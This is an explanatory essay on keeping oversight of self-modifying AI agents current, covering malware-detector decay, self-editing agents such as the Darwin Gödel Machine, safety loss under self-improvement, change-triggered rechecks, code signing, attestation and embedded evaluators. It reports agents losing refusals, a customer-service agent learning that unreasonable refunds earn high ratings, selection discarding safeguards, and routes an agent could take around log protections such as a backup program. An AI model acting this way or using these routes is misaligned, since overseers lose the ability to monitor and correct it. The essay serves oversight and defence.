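Some programs were rewriting themselves to avoid recognition long before AI agents existed. Early antivirus software looked for signatures, strings of bytes copied from known malicious programs. Writers of malicious software, or malware, responded with programs that encrypt most of their code with a new key whenever they copy themselves. If a signature consists of the bytes 12, 40 and 7, and the new key adds 5 to every byte, the copy contains 17, 45 and 12, so the signature doesn't match. The copy still does the same thing, because a short routine decrypts the code before it runs. Antivirus companies could recognise that routine, so some malware varies the routine too, or replaces all the program's instructions with equivalent ones.

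A signature is an exact detail, so it goes out of date as easily as a line number. Many detectors now use machine learning to look for more general features, such as the permissions an app requests, which last longer but also go out of date.

### How malware detectors lose accuracy

Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, tested two well-known detectors on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malware. They measured F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged apps that are malware) with recall (the share of malware that the detector flags):

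F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The malware detectors scored 0.91 and 0.83 when the training and test sets both mixed apps from 2014 to 2016. When the researchers trained them on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from the next two years, the scores fell to 0.58 and 0.32. Malware comes in families of similar programs, and in the mixed test the detectors had usually trained on a relative of each malicious app, even if its family would not yet have existed when a detector in real use was trained. A team that tests a monitor on a random mixture of an agent's old and new versions would overestimate the monitor's performance in the same way.

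*McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer test with 858,859 apps from 2013 to 2025. The table shows one detector trained on apps from 2013 and never updated, and another retrained every month with labels for 400 new apps. AUC measures ranking, as it does for probes.

| Year of the test apps | F1, never updated | AUC, never updated | F1, retrained monthly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
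| 2016–2017 | 0.40 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| 2018–2025 | 0.36 | 0.84 | 0.71 |

The first detector's F1 scores varied widely between years, so 0.40 and 0.36 are not clearly different. AUC fell much less than F1. The old detector still ranked most malware above most harmless apps, and part of its drop in F1 probably came from a threshold that no longer fitted, as with Shire and Kim's probes.

Retraining slowed the decline but did not stop it, and an extended version of the earlier paper, *TESSERACT* (2024), also found that retrained detectors may not stay consistent. The labeling work is modest, since 400 labels a month is about 13 a day. *DRMD* (2025) cites an estimate that an average company can review 80 samples a day by hand, compared with as many as 10,000 new apps a day in Google's store.

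Perhaps the most useful finding for an overseer is that the harmless apps changed more than the malware. Kamol and colleagues compared each year's apps with those from 2013 and found the largest shift in how harmless apps' functions call one another, probably because Android and its programming tools kept changing. Much of the decay may therefore have nothing to do with evasion. A monitor's picture of normal behaviour can go out of date even if the bad behaviour it looks for stays the same. (The data also don't separate malware that rewrote itself from malware that its authors rewrote.)

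Two newer detectors use AI agents to judge an app's purpose. In *Moirae* (2026), a conventional detector's accuracy fell from 92% on apps from 2017 to 62% on apps from 2021, while the agents' accuracy stayed between about 87% and 92%. A similar system in *MARD* (2026) kept an F1 score above 0.84 over the same five years. These results fit the idea that knowledge of purpose outlasts knowledge of details. But the language models in these systems were probably trained on text written after 2021, some of which may describe the malware in the test. If so, the comparison breaks Pendlebury and colleagues' rule that training data must predate test data, and the agents' real advantage is smaller than measured.

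### An agent that edits its own code

In 2007 Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. Their system starts with one simple coding agent and then repeats five steps:

1. A fixed procedure picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.
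2. That agent reads the logs of its own test results and proposes a new feature for itself.
3. It edits its own code to add the feature, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks, then 50 more if it can still edit code, and another 140 if it is among the best.
5. The archive keeps every new agent that runs and can still edit code, even if it scored badly.

A run produced 80 agents in about two weeks, or about one every four hours. The best agent solved 50% of the tasks in SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems, compared with 20% for the original. The changes were ordinary engineering, such as letting an agent view part of a file instead of all of it, or having it attempt a task several times and using a model to choose the best attempt.

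The 80 agents branch like a family tree, so the best one is fewer than 80 edits away from the original. Branching also allows outdated knowledge to become accurate again. If one agent adds the missing length check and the procedure later returns to an ancestor without it, the team's file name causes a crash again.

### A model that writes its own training data

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a system that changes a model's weights instead of code. The model reads a passage and writes a list of statements that follow from it. The system uses LoRA to fine-tune the model on the passage and these statements, then tests it on questions without showing the passage again. Further training rewards the model for writing statements that lead to better answers. Accuracy reached 47.0%, compared with 33.5% for fine-tuning on the passage alone. In a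 second experiment, on visual puzzles, the model also chose training settings such as the learning rate.

| | Darwin Gödel Machine | SEAL |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | The agent's code, including its tools, instructions and workflow | The model's weights, through small updates |
| How often | About one new agent every four hours | One trial update every 30 to 45 seconds |
| What people can read afterwards | Every version, its code changes and its test results | The text and settings behind each update, but not what the weights learned from them |
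| What stays fixed | The language model, the tests, and the rules for the archive and for choosing parents | The tests and the training loop |

SEAL discards most of its trial updates. When Zweiger and colleagues instead kept the updates and applied them one after another, the model gradually got worse at answering questions about earlier passages. SEAL's training examples can also go out of date, like an overseer's knowledge of the model. An example that helped one version may not help the next, so SEAL trains only on examples that the current version produced.

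### Systems that change more of themselves

*Hyperagents* (2026) extends the Darwin Gödel Machine by putting the part that does the tasks and the part that decides how to improve the agent into one program, which can edit all of itself. The system still keeps an archive of earlier versions.

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes several related systems. The Huxley-Gödel Machine scores an agent by how well all its descendants perform. Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its tools while working on a task, so an overseer's description of those tools could be wrong before the task is finished. Gödel Agent uses monkey patching, which replaces functions inside a running program, so an overseer who compared only the files on disk could miss the change.

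### Safety lost as agents change

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, measured how safety changes when agents improve themselves at ordinary tasks. One coding agent spent three rounds solving programming problems and saving notes on what had worked. It refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code beforehand and 54.4% with the notes in its memory, although its weights had not changed.

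Another system spent 20 rounds reorganising its workflow to write better code, and its refusal rate fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The final workflow seemed harmless. It made three independent attempts at each request and picked the best answer. But it tended to choose detailed answers, and when the request was harmful, the more detailed answer was often more dangerous. Someone who knew every step of this workflow could still have failed to predict its effect.

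Safety did not always decline at the same pace. Models that trained on tasks they had made up became less safe gradually over 200 steps. A simulated customer-service agent behaved steadily for 50 rounds, but its safety had dropped sharply by round 60. According to the logs, between those rounds it granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and concluded that refunds earn high ratings. Shao and colleagues used only ten test requests at each check, so the timing is rough, but this single event seems to have made earlier test results out of date.

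Simple repairs helped a little. Telling the coding agent to treat its notes as references rather than rules raised its refusal rate to 66.9%, and adding a safety instruction to the workflow raised that system's rate to 13.1%.

Even harmless training data can cause a gradual loss. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026), researchers repeatedly trained models on their own safe outputs, and the models became less safe over successive rounds. They tested two model families, with up to 32 billion weights. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the arithmetic for small losses of this kind. If each generation keeps 99% of the previous one's compliance with safety rules, 50 generations keep

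0.99^50 = 0.61

which is a loss of about 40%, even though no single step would look alarming. The 1% is an assumption, and the service agent's collapse shows that real losses can be much less even.

*Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that a correct final program doesn't show that earlier generations ran safely. It also found that after new tests had exposed a failure, the old scores could still rank the faulty program above a repaired one in the archive.

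### The slower loop inside AI laboratories

AI companies run a slower version of this loop that still includes people. Models write most of the code at the leading laboratories and do part of the research that goes into their successors. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) measures how much coding agents speed up this work and where they still fall short. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own.

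The agents' success depended heavily on the kind of work. Udinmwen reports that they succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models.

These figures measure labour, but they also give some idea of who understands the code. A person who steps in when an agent is failing at a task learns something about it. When an agent finishes alone, perhaps nobody has read the code closely, and Oertel and colleagues' experiment suggests that people find far fewer errors in programs they had no part in writing. For now, people probably know the inference software better than they know the tools that monitor training, because agents still need more help with the inference software.

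This loop takes weeks or months instead of hours. For example, eleven weeks passed between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. But each pass through the loop can change the weights, the code and the tests together, so counting releases would make the system look more stable than it is.

### How well the earlier rates carry over

Most of the measured rates for ordinary software come from systems that people change. They may not hold for a system that changes itself, most obviously because it can change much faster. A fact with a half-life of 69 changes would have a half-life of 12 days at the Darwin Gödel Machine's pace, or 52 minutes if SEAL kept an update every 45 seconds. An overseer can therefore learn almost nothing about such systems from an open-source project's half-life in years, though the rate per change might still be useful. Even the rate per change may underestimate how fast knowledge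 of the Darwin Gödel Machine goes out of date, because one change there adds a whole feature.

The pace of change could also rise. In *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, Lermen (2026) combines growth in computing power with gains in efficiency and calculates that the effective computing power available to AI laboratories doubles about every 3.7 months. If a system starts at one change a day and its pace doubles that fast, the half-life of the same fact falls from 69 days to 58, and a similar fact learned a year later would have a half-life of about a week. Lermen acknowledges that slow experiments, limited data or scarce hardware could prevent this kind of growth.

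Self-modification can also change more of a system than ordinary maintenance does. A programmer who changes a project's file handling usually leaves the company's hiring rules and release procedure alone, but an agent like the one in *Hyperagents* can edit both its file handling and the way it chooses future edits. This undermines any survival curve, because such curves assume that later changes resemble earlier ones. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) similarly argues that people have to recheck safety guarantees whenever the improvement mechanism changes.

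Some self-modifying systems keep better records than human programmers do. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive preserves every working agent and links it to its parent, whereas human developers often forget why they made a change. But people would struggle to read everything such systems could produce. Lermen imagines 10,000 automated researchers, each producing 1,000 tokens a second, or about 10^12 tokens a day in total. A thousand people reading full time would get through about 10^8 words a day, which is one ten-thousandth as much. Overseers wouldn't need to read all of it, since most of the tokens would be reasoning about ideas that never change the system. But even if only one token in a hundred described a lasting change, those tokens would still amount to about a hundred times what the thousand people could read.

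Ordinary software has no information about what its overseers know, but an AI agent may have some. Each agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine reads its own test logs before deciding what to change, so it has information about what the tests measured and where it failed, though nothing suggests that it had information about what else its makers had noticed. Malware offers the closest earlier evidence, because malware writers adapt to detectors. However, the fact that malware detectors become less accurate over time can't show how much such knowledge matters, because harmless apps changed even more than malware did.

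Selection may remove the weaknesses that an overseer is relying on. If a test includes an overlong file name, an agent that crashes on it loses a point, and its descendants may add a length check. Selection pressure against a rare fault is weak, because one failure in 60 tasks lowers the score by 1.7 percentage points, while chance typically moves it by about six. A weakness that never shows up in the tests doesn't affect the score, so how long it lasts depends on ordinary code turnover.

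The team's own checks could change that. If the team tries the crashing file name on every version and the crashes appear in logs the agent reads, the agent has a reason to fix the fault. Using an exploit in ordinary software may also reveal it, but somebody else has to notice and write the patch.

Selection can also remove safety features. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* argues that safety checks reduce performance, so agents will lose them unless keeping them raises the score. An overseer may therefore find that the agent has repaired a convenient weakness and dropped a useful safeguard because both changes raised its score.

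### Reasons to expect slower decay

Many self-edits are much less drastic than "rewrites itself" suggests. The Darwin Gödel Machine never changed its language model, and most of the improvements Zhang and colleagues describe are to how the agent views files, edits them and retries tasks. Many details in a description of the original agent would have gone out of date, but the description might still have been right that commands go through one tool and file edits through another. The sandbox and time limits were outside the code that the agent could edit. Zhang and colleagues also monitored the changes and found no sign of harmful behaviour.

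Unchanged weights should help probes in particular, because they rule out the shift in activations that made Duan's probes outdated after fine-tuning. However, new instructions and saved notes change the model's input, so a probe may be applied to kinds of text that were not in its training data. Nobody seems to have tested whether a harmfulness probe would still have worked on Shao and colleagues' coding agent after its refusal rate fell by almost half. It might have, because the model could still recognise a harmful request even when it complied.

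The weights may not stay the same for long, because developers can replace the model inside an agent that has improved itself. When Zhang and colleagues replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent's score rose to 59.5%. The self-written code was still useful with the new model, so developers have good reason to make such a swap. Anyone relying on probes would have to start again as soon as the model was replaced.

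If an agent edits only its tools and instructions, keeps a full archive and runs on a fixed model, an overseer's knowledge of its design and the model's internals should therefore last much longer than the number of edits suggests. Earlier results about the agent's behaviour can still go out of date, since the largest measured losses of safety came from changes to memory and workflow alone.

### What anyone can prove about a successor

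An overseer would not need to follow every change if the system could prove in advance that each new version was safe. Zhang and colleagues gave up on proofs because they think it is impossible in practice to prove that most changes to an AI system will help. For example, an extra testing tool may help one model but hinder another.

There is also no checker, even in principle, that can correctly report for every program whether it would ever alter the logs. If a program P never touches the logs, and a line that alters them is added at the end, the new program alters the logs exactly when P finishes. A checker that was always right would therefore reveal whether P finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do this for every program. Rice's theorem extends the result to every question about what programs compute, except trivial ones whose answer is the same for all programs.

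This result doesn't rule out proofs about particular programs. An overseer could accept only successors that come with a proof of safety, though that would mean rejecting some safe ones. The result also depends on unlimited running time. If every run must stop within an hour, trying every possible input would in principle settle the question, but there are far too many inputs for that to be practical.

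Suppose an agent has to approve its own successor, trusts only what it can prove in some formal system, and wants the successor to reason in the same system. It would like to prove that whatever the successor proves is true. That would also prove the system consistent, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out for any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* cites research on how an agent might still justify trusting a successor that it can't fully simulate, and proofs that idealised agents preserve their goals under certain conditions. Those proofs are far from applying to language models, whose goals nobody can yet write down precisely.

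Proving something about the agent's surroundings is often easier than proving something about the agent itself. If the operating system lets only a separate account write to the logs, the team has to show that this rule works and that the agent can't change it. No successor can then write to the logs, whatever its code, until somebody changes the operating system or gives the agent the other account's password.

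## Keeping knowledge current

A rule in the operating system can protect the logs from any number of the agent's successors. No similar rule can keep a probe, a saved file name or last month's test results accurate as the agent changes, so somebody has to recheck them. The team can't realistically recheck everything every five hours, so it has to decide what to recheck and when.

### Checking after changes instead of on dates

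Suppose the agent gets 40 small edits in one week and none in the next three, and each edit has a 1% chance of ending any given fact. A team that inspects every Friday makes four inspections in that time. Just before the first, each fact is only 67% likely to still hold, and the team finds nothing new in the other three. A team that inspects after every tenth edit also makes four inspections, but each fact is always at least 90% likely to hold.

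The team can set triggers for other changes in the same way. To keep a fact at least 90% likely to hold, the running total c₁N₁ + c₂N₂ + … since the last check must stay below

ln(1/0.9) = 0.105

At 1% per edit, ten small edits use up nearly all of this allowance. Quantization made 1.9% of Duan's probes stale, so quantizing the model uses up less than a fifth of a probe's allowance. LoRA fine-tuning made 43.3% of them stale, which gives c = 0.57, more than five times the allowance. So a single fine-tune is enough to trigger a check of every probe. For a new model, the team has no value of c and should assume that everything it learned from the old weights is out of date.

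| Change | Check before relying on the agent again | Can wait |
|---|---|---|
| Small edit to the code | The saved file name, and whether an unapproved command still fails | Probes, if the edit leaves the model's instructions and inputs alone |
| Fine-tune | Probe rankings and thresholds, refusal tests, the saved message | The map of the code |
| New model | All of the above, with new probes and a new search for weaknesses | The design of the surrounding software, if nobody changed it |

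Any edit to the checker, the logging or the permissions should trigger the full set of containment tests, because even a one-word change can open a way out of the sandbox.

A trigger also has to detect the change. The team can compute a hash of each file, a short string that changes if any character in the file changes, and compare it with the hash from the last check. The team needs to hash the weights, instructions, tools and saved memory as well as the code. This works even if the agent keeps no change log, as long as the agent can't alter the comparison program.

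Some checks still belong on the calendar, because a new attack technique can make old findings false while every hash stays the same.

### Rules that already require new checks

Medical device makers have a similar problem when they retrain the software in an approved device. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains how a company can get planned changes approved in advance. The company describes the changes, their likely impact, and how it will develop, validate and install them. If the agency accepts the plan, the company doesn't need a new submission for each planned change.

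Each plan describes its own modifications and performance specifications, and the FDA recommends a "limited number" of modifications, according to FDA Law Blog (2025). The guidance contains no general pass mark. Some changes still need a new submission, and *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) mentions a flowchart for deciding which.

Developers of an agent could write a similar plan. They might promise to fine-tune it only on customer conversations, rerun the probes and refusal tests each time, and withhold any version in which a probe's AUC falls by 0.05. The main benefit is that they set the limit before they see the results, when they have less reason to loosen it. But a plan covers only changes that somebody can describe beforehand. The Darwin Gödel Machine generates new features as it runs, so nearly every version would fall outside such a plan.

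AI laboratories used to set numerical thresholds for when to retest their models. OpenAI's safety framework of December 2023 called for new tests whenever effective computing power more than doubled. In May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test at every sixfold increase and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. In October 2024, Anthropic set the limits at a fourfold increase or six months of accumulated improvements. All three companies have since revised their frameworks.

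If effective computing power doubles every 3.7 months, as Lermen calculates, it grows fourfold in 7.4 months and sixfold in 9.6. These three increases were meant as triggers for spotting dangerous new abilities. They would do little to keep a probe current, because an afternoon of fine-tuning can make it out of date.

Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 argued that its conclusions also applied to future models within a stated scope, according to *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Stating the scope of any finding is sensible because the next overseer can see at once whether a new version falls outside it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, now wants a law requiring a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a new frontier model or using one internally.

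The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to the most advanced models, and its drafters expected it to cover about 5 to 15 companies. The underlying rules took effect on 2 August 2025, and enforcement was due to begin a year later, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

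Like the table above, the code separates quick checks from full ones. Developers who sign it promise to run lighter tests at trigger points throughout a model's life, according to the text on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page. They can define these points by time, computing power, stage of development, number of users or what the model can access. They also promise a full risk assessment before release and again under the conditions in Measure 7.6, such as when a material change like further training or new tools has undermined the case for the model's safety. The measure also requires an updated report every six months for a company's most capable models, with exceptions such as when a model hasn't changed.

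Under the code, developers need not repeat the parts of an earlier assessment that are "still appropriate", and they decide which parts those are. They also choose and justify their own trigger points. A company that fine-tunes its agent every five hours could sign the code, test lightly once a month and still comply with its text, as long as its justification held up.

### Parts the agent can't alter

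Checking takes less work when fewer things can change. Suppose the agent can edit its source code but can't install the result. It has to send the code to a separate build server, where the code must pass human review or tests. The server then turns the approved code into a program and signs it, using a private key to produce a number that anyone can check with the matching public key. The agent's machine runs only programs with a valid signature.

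A signature shows who approved a program, but not that the program matches the source code the approver read. In 2020, investigators found that intruders had broken into the build system of the software company SolarWinds and added malicious code to its updates. SolarWinds had signed the updates and sent them to its customers.

Reproducible builds help defend against an intruder who corrupts a machine used to build software. Developers remove everything that varies from one build to the next, such as the time of day, so that the same source always produces the same program. Several people then build it on separate machines and compare hashes. If the hashes match, an intruder could only have altered the program by corrupting every machine in the same way, which is possible through a shared tool. In 1984, Ken Thompson described a compiler that adds a backdoor to the programs it builds and passes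 the trick on to later compilers. If everyone uses that compiler, their hashes match even though their programs are unsafe.

Hardware attestation lets an overseer check from a distance what a machine has loaded. While the machine starts up, a security chip keeps a running value. Before each component starts, the chip receives its hash and computes

new value = hash(old value, hash of the next component)

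Software can't set this value directly, so in practice the machine reaches the expected value only by loading the expected components in the expected order. The overseer then sends a random number, and the chip signs it together with the value, using a key that never leaves the chip. The random number prevents the machine from reusing an old answer.

Ordinary attestation of this kind doesn't show what happened after loading. An agent that replaces functions inside its own running program would still produce the right value. Someone with physical access may also be able to extract the chip's key. In 2025, an attack called TEE.fail did this to recent server processors with equipment that cost less than $1,000.

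Permissions and keys can be even simpler to check. For example, a team can confirm in minutes that the agent's account can't write to the logs and that only two employees hold the key to the power controller.

Facts like these last longer because only changes made by people can make them outdated. A half-life of 69 changes would be about two weeks for the agent's own code, which changes every five hours, but almost six years for a permission system that administrators change once a month.

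That estimate leaves out ways the agent could get around the permission system without changing it. Mythos Preview found flaws in every major operating system, so a capable agent might find one in the system that protects the logs. It might not need a flaw. Suppose the agent can't write to the logs but can ask a backup program to restore old files. If the backup program can overwrite the logs, the agent can erase yesterday's entries without breaking any rule. Administrators also grant temporary access and forget to remove it. The team should therefore have the agent's account attempt the forbidden actions, both directly and through every program that takes its requests.

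### Continuing access to a developer's work

An outside overseer may not learn that a system has changed until its next visit. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early versions before release since GPT-4. But Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a model can do harm inside the company long before that, and that many risks depend on the company's own monitors and procedures. Apollo, which tests models for deception, wants evaluators to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees.

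METR has moved in that direction. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, it assessed AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI during a single month. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR staff were on site with company equipment and internal tools.

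METR's first report from inside Anthropic took just over eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time. They conducted about fifteen interviews and studied internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Answering one question, how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, took roughly half a year of one person's work.

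How fast AI models improve also affects how long reports on them stay current. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. At twice the pace, the models improve as much in eleven weeks as they used to in twenty-two. METR published the report on 5 November, when its earliest evidence was twelve weeks old.

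Readers will find it hard to tell when the conclusions of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) are out of date. The report says METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could help other developers. Readers can't check whether the facts behind a conclusion have changed if they don't know what those facts are, so they depend on METR to check again.

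In November, OpenAI began a pilot with four outside groups, which it lists in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Six people from Apollo will spend four months there examining training, testing and internal use. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will analyse the insides of models during training. Transluce will spend six weeks on OpenAI's own alignment tests.

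According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. They can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will see them. The public will therefore learn only about released models, which may be behind the ones in use inside the company. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

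Transluce says this is not employee-level access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised that level of access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive.

A more basic objection is that the companies can withdraw the access. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because it has too few staff, close social ties to the company and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR took no payment for its work there, but Anthropic is paying another evaluator, the consulting company Accenture. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years, according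 to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

Gyges is right about authority. If a company ends the arrangement after a disagreement, the evaluators' knowledge starts to go out of date that day, perhaps when it matters most. While they have access, though, evaluators who can ask an engineer why a change was made should know the system much better than people who see only the finished model.

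### Holding the system still

The first findings of a long inspection may be out of date before it ends. Suppose a full inspection takes 14 days, the agent changes every five hours, and each change has a 1% chance of making a given finding out of date. A finding made at the start then has about a 49% chance of being out of date by the end.

| How the team inspects | Findings that are true of the running agent on day 14 |
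|---|---|
| It studies a copy made on the first day | 51% |
| It studies the running agent, learning facts at a steady pace | 73% |
| The developers stop all changes until it finishes | 100% |

Studying a fixed copy has one advantage over studying the agent as it changes, because all the findings describe the same version and fit together. The findings can be both consistent and current only if the agent itself is paused.

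In November 2026, Anthropic began an experiment in which it waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving future models' capabilities. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes the commitment and considers it hopelessly inadequate. He supposes six more generations might separate today's models from far more dangerous ones, in which case the waits would total twelve weeks.

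During the wait, Anthropic can still fine-tune the model and use it for other work. The wait is useful to an overseer because it keeps the model from helping design its successor before anyone has examined the model. Two weeks is enough time to refit probes or realign old ones and to search for new jailbreaks, but not nearly enough for an assessment like METR's.

Amodei's proposal for legislation has a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. METR's eleven weeks would fit into 90 days but not 60. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives estimates from a model by Lifland's group, in which a 14-day wait after every improvement delays the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and a 60-to-90-day wait by about two months. These are medians with wide uncertainty. Lifland considers the delay a benefit, since he would like a longer wait.

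Anthropic has also put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. That gives overseers more time with the current models, but Lifland's group expects it to delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, partly because other research continues.

### Relearning a system with AI

If learning a system from scratch became quick enough, how fast old knowledge went out of date would matter much less. Something like this has happened with old video games. Hobbyists reconstruct the games' source code from the finished programs, which used to take volunteer teams years. They have since started using AI to do it, according to 404 Media's *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down...* (October 2026). The hobbyist site decomp.dev announced that it was closing because AI had broken the community side of the work.

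Decompilation suits AI agents because a computer can check the result without a person's judgment, as TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (October 2026) explains. In one common method, the agent writes source code for a function, compiles it and compares the output with the original program. If any bytes differ, it tries again.

An overseer who already has a program's source code gains little directly from being able to rebuild it. Outsiders gain more, because they can study programs whose makers kept the source secret, which reduces the overseer's lead. The overseer can gain more than outsiders if an agent rewrites its own running program and leaves no readable source. An overseer who can pause the agent and copy its memory could rebuild the source of that exact version, which outsiders may never see. With notes on the previous version, the overseer needs to study only the functions that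 changed.

But people can recover a program's source code without understanding the program. The code can match the program byte for byte without showing why a check exists or what would happen if somebody removed it. Oertel and colleagues' participants missed many errors in other people's programs even when they had the source. An AI tool could also write an explanation, but a byte comparison can't show that the explanation is right.

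A partial substitute is to test the tool's predictions. For example, if the tool reports that commands reach the runner only through the checker, the team can send a hundred commands that the checker should block and see whether any run. The tool should also use a different model from the agent's, because two copies of the same model are likely to miss the same mistakes.

Much of an agent's behaviour comes from its model's weights, and nobody has an equally good way to rebuild a readable program from those. For now, being able to relearn a system easily mainly helps with the code around the model.

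### The cost of looking often

Constant inspection can slow useful work, and developers may object to it for that reason. The delay depends on which checks have to finish before a release. If quick tests take 20 minutes, a five-hour cycle becomes about 7% longer. A 13-hour survey of what the agent refuses would make the cycle more than three times as long, so it should usually run alongside the updates. It should finish before the release when the model or the containment system changes, because a mistake there would do more harm than a long delay.

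The objection that frequent checks turn into box-ticking is harder to answer, because people do get worse at finding things they seldom see. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools in pictures that resembled airport X-rays. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one in a hundred did. An inspector who has approved 500 harmless updates in a row is also looking for something that rarely appears.

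Automating the routine checks prevents boredom but not complacency, since a test that always passes may no longer be testing anything. The team can check for this by planting faults, such as changing "and" to "or" in a test copy of the runner or removing the length check from a version that has one, and seeing whether its process catches them. If the process catches 13 of 20, the team should assume that it also misses about a third of real faults of the same kind.

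Occasional attacks by a skilled outsider find faults that nobody thought to plant in a test. METR reports that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring agents and discovered several new vulnerabilities. An overseer with a limited budget would probably learn more from a few such exercises each year than from having people read every change.
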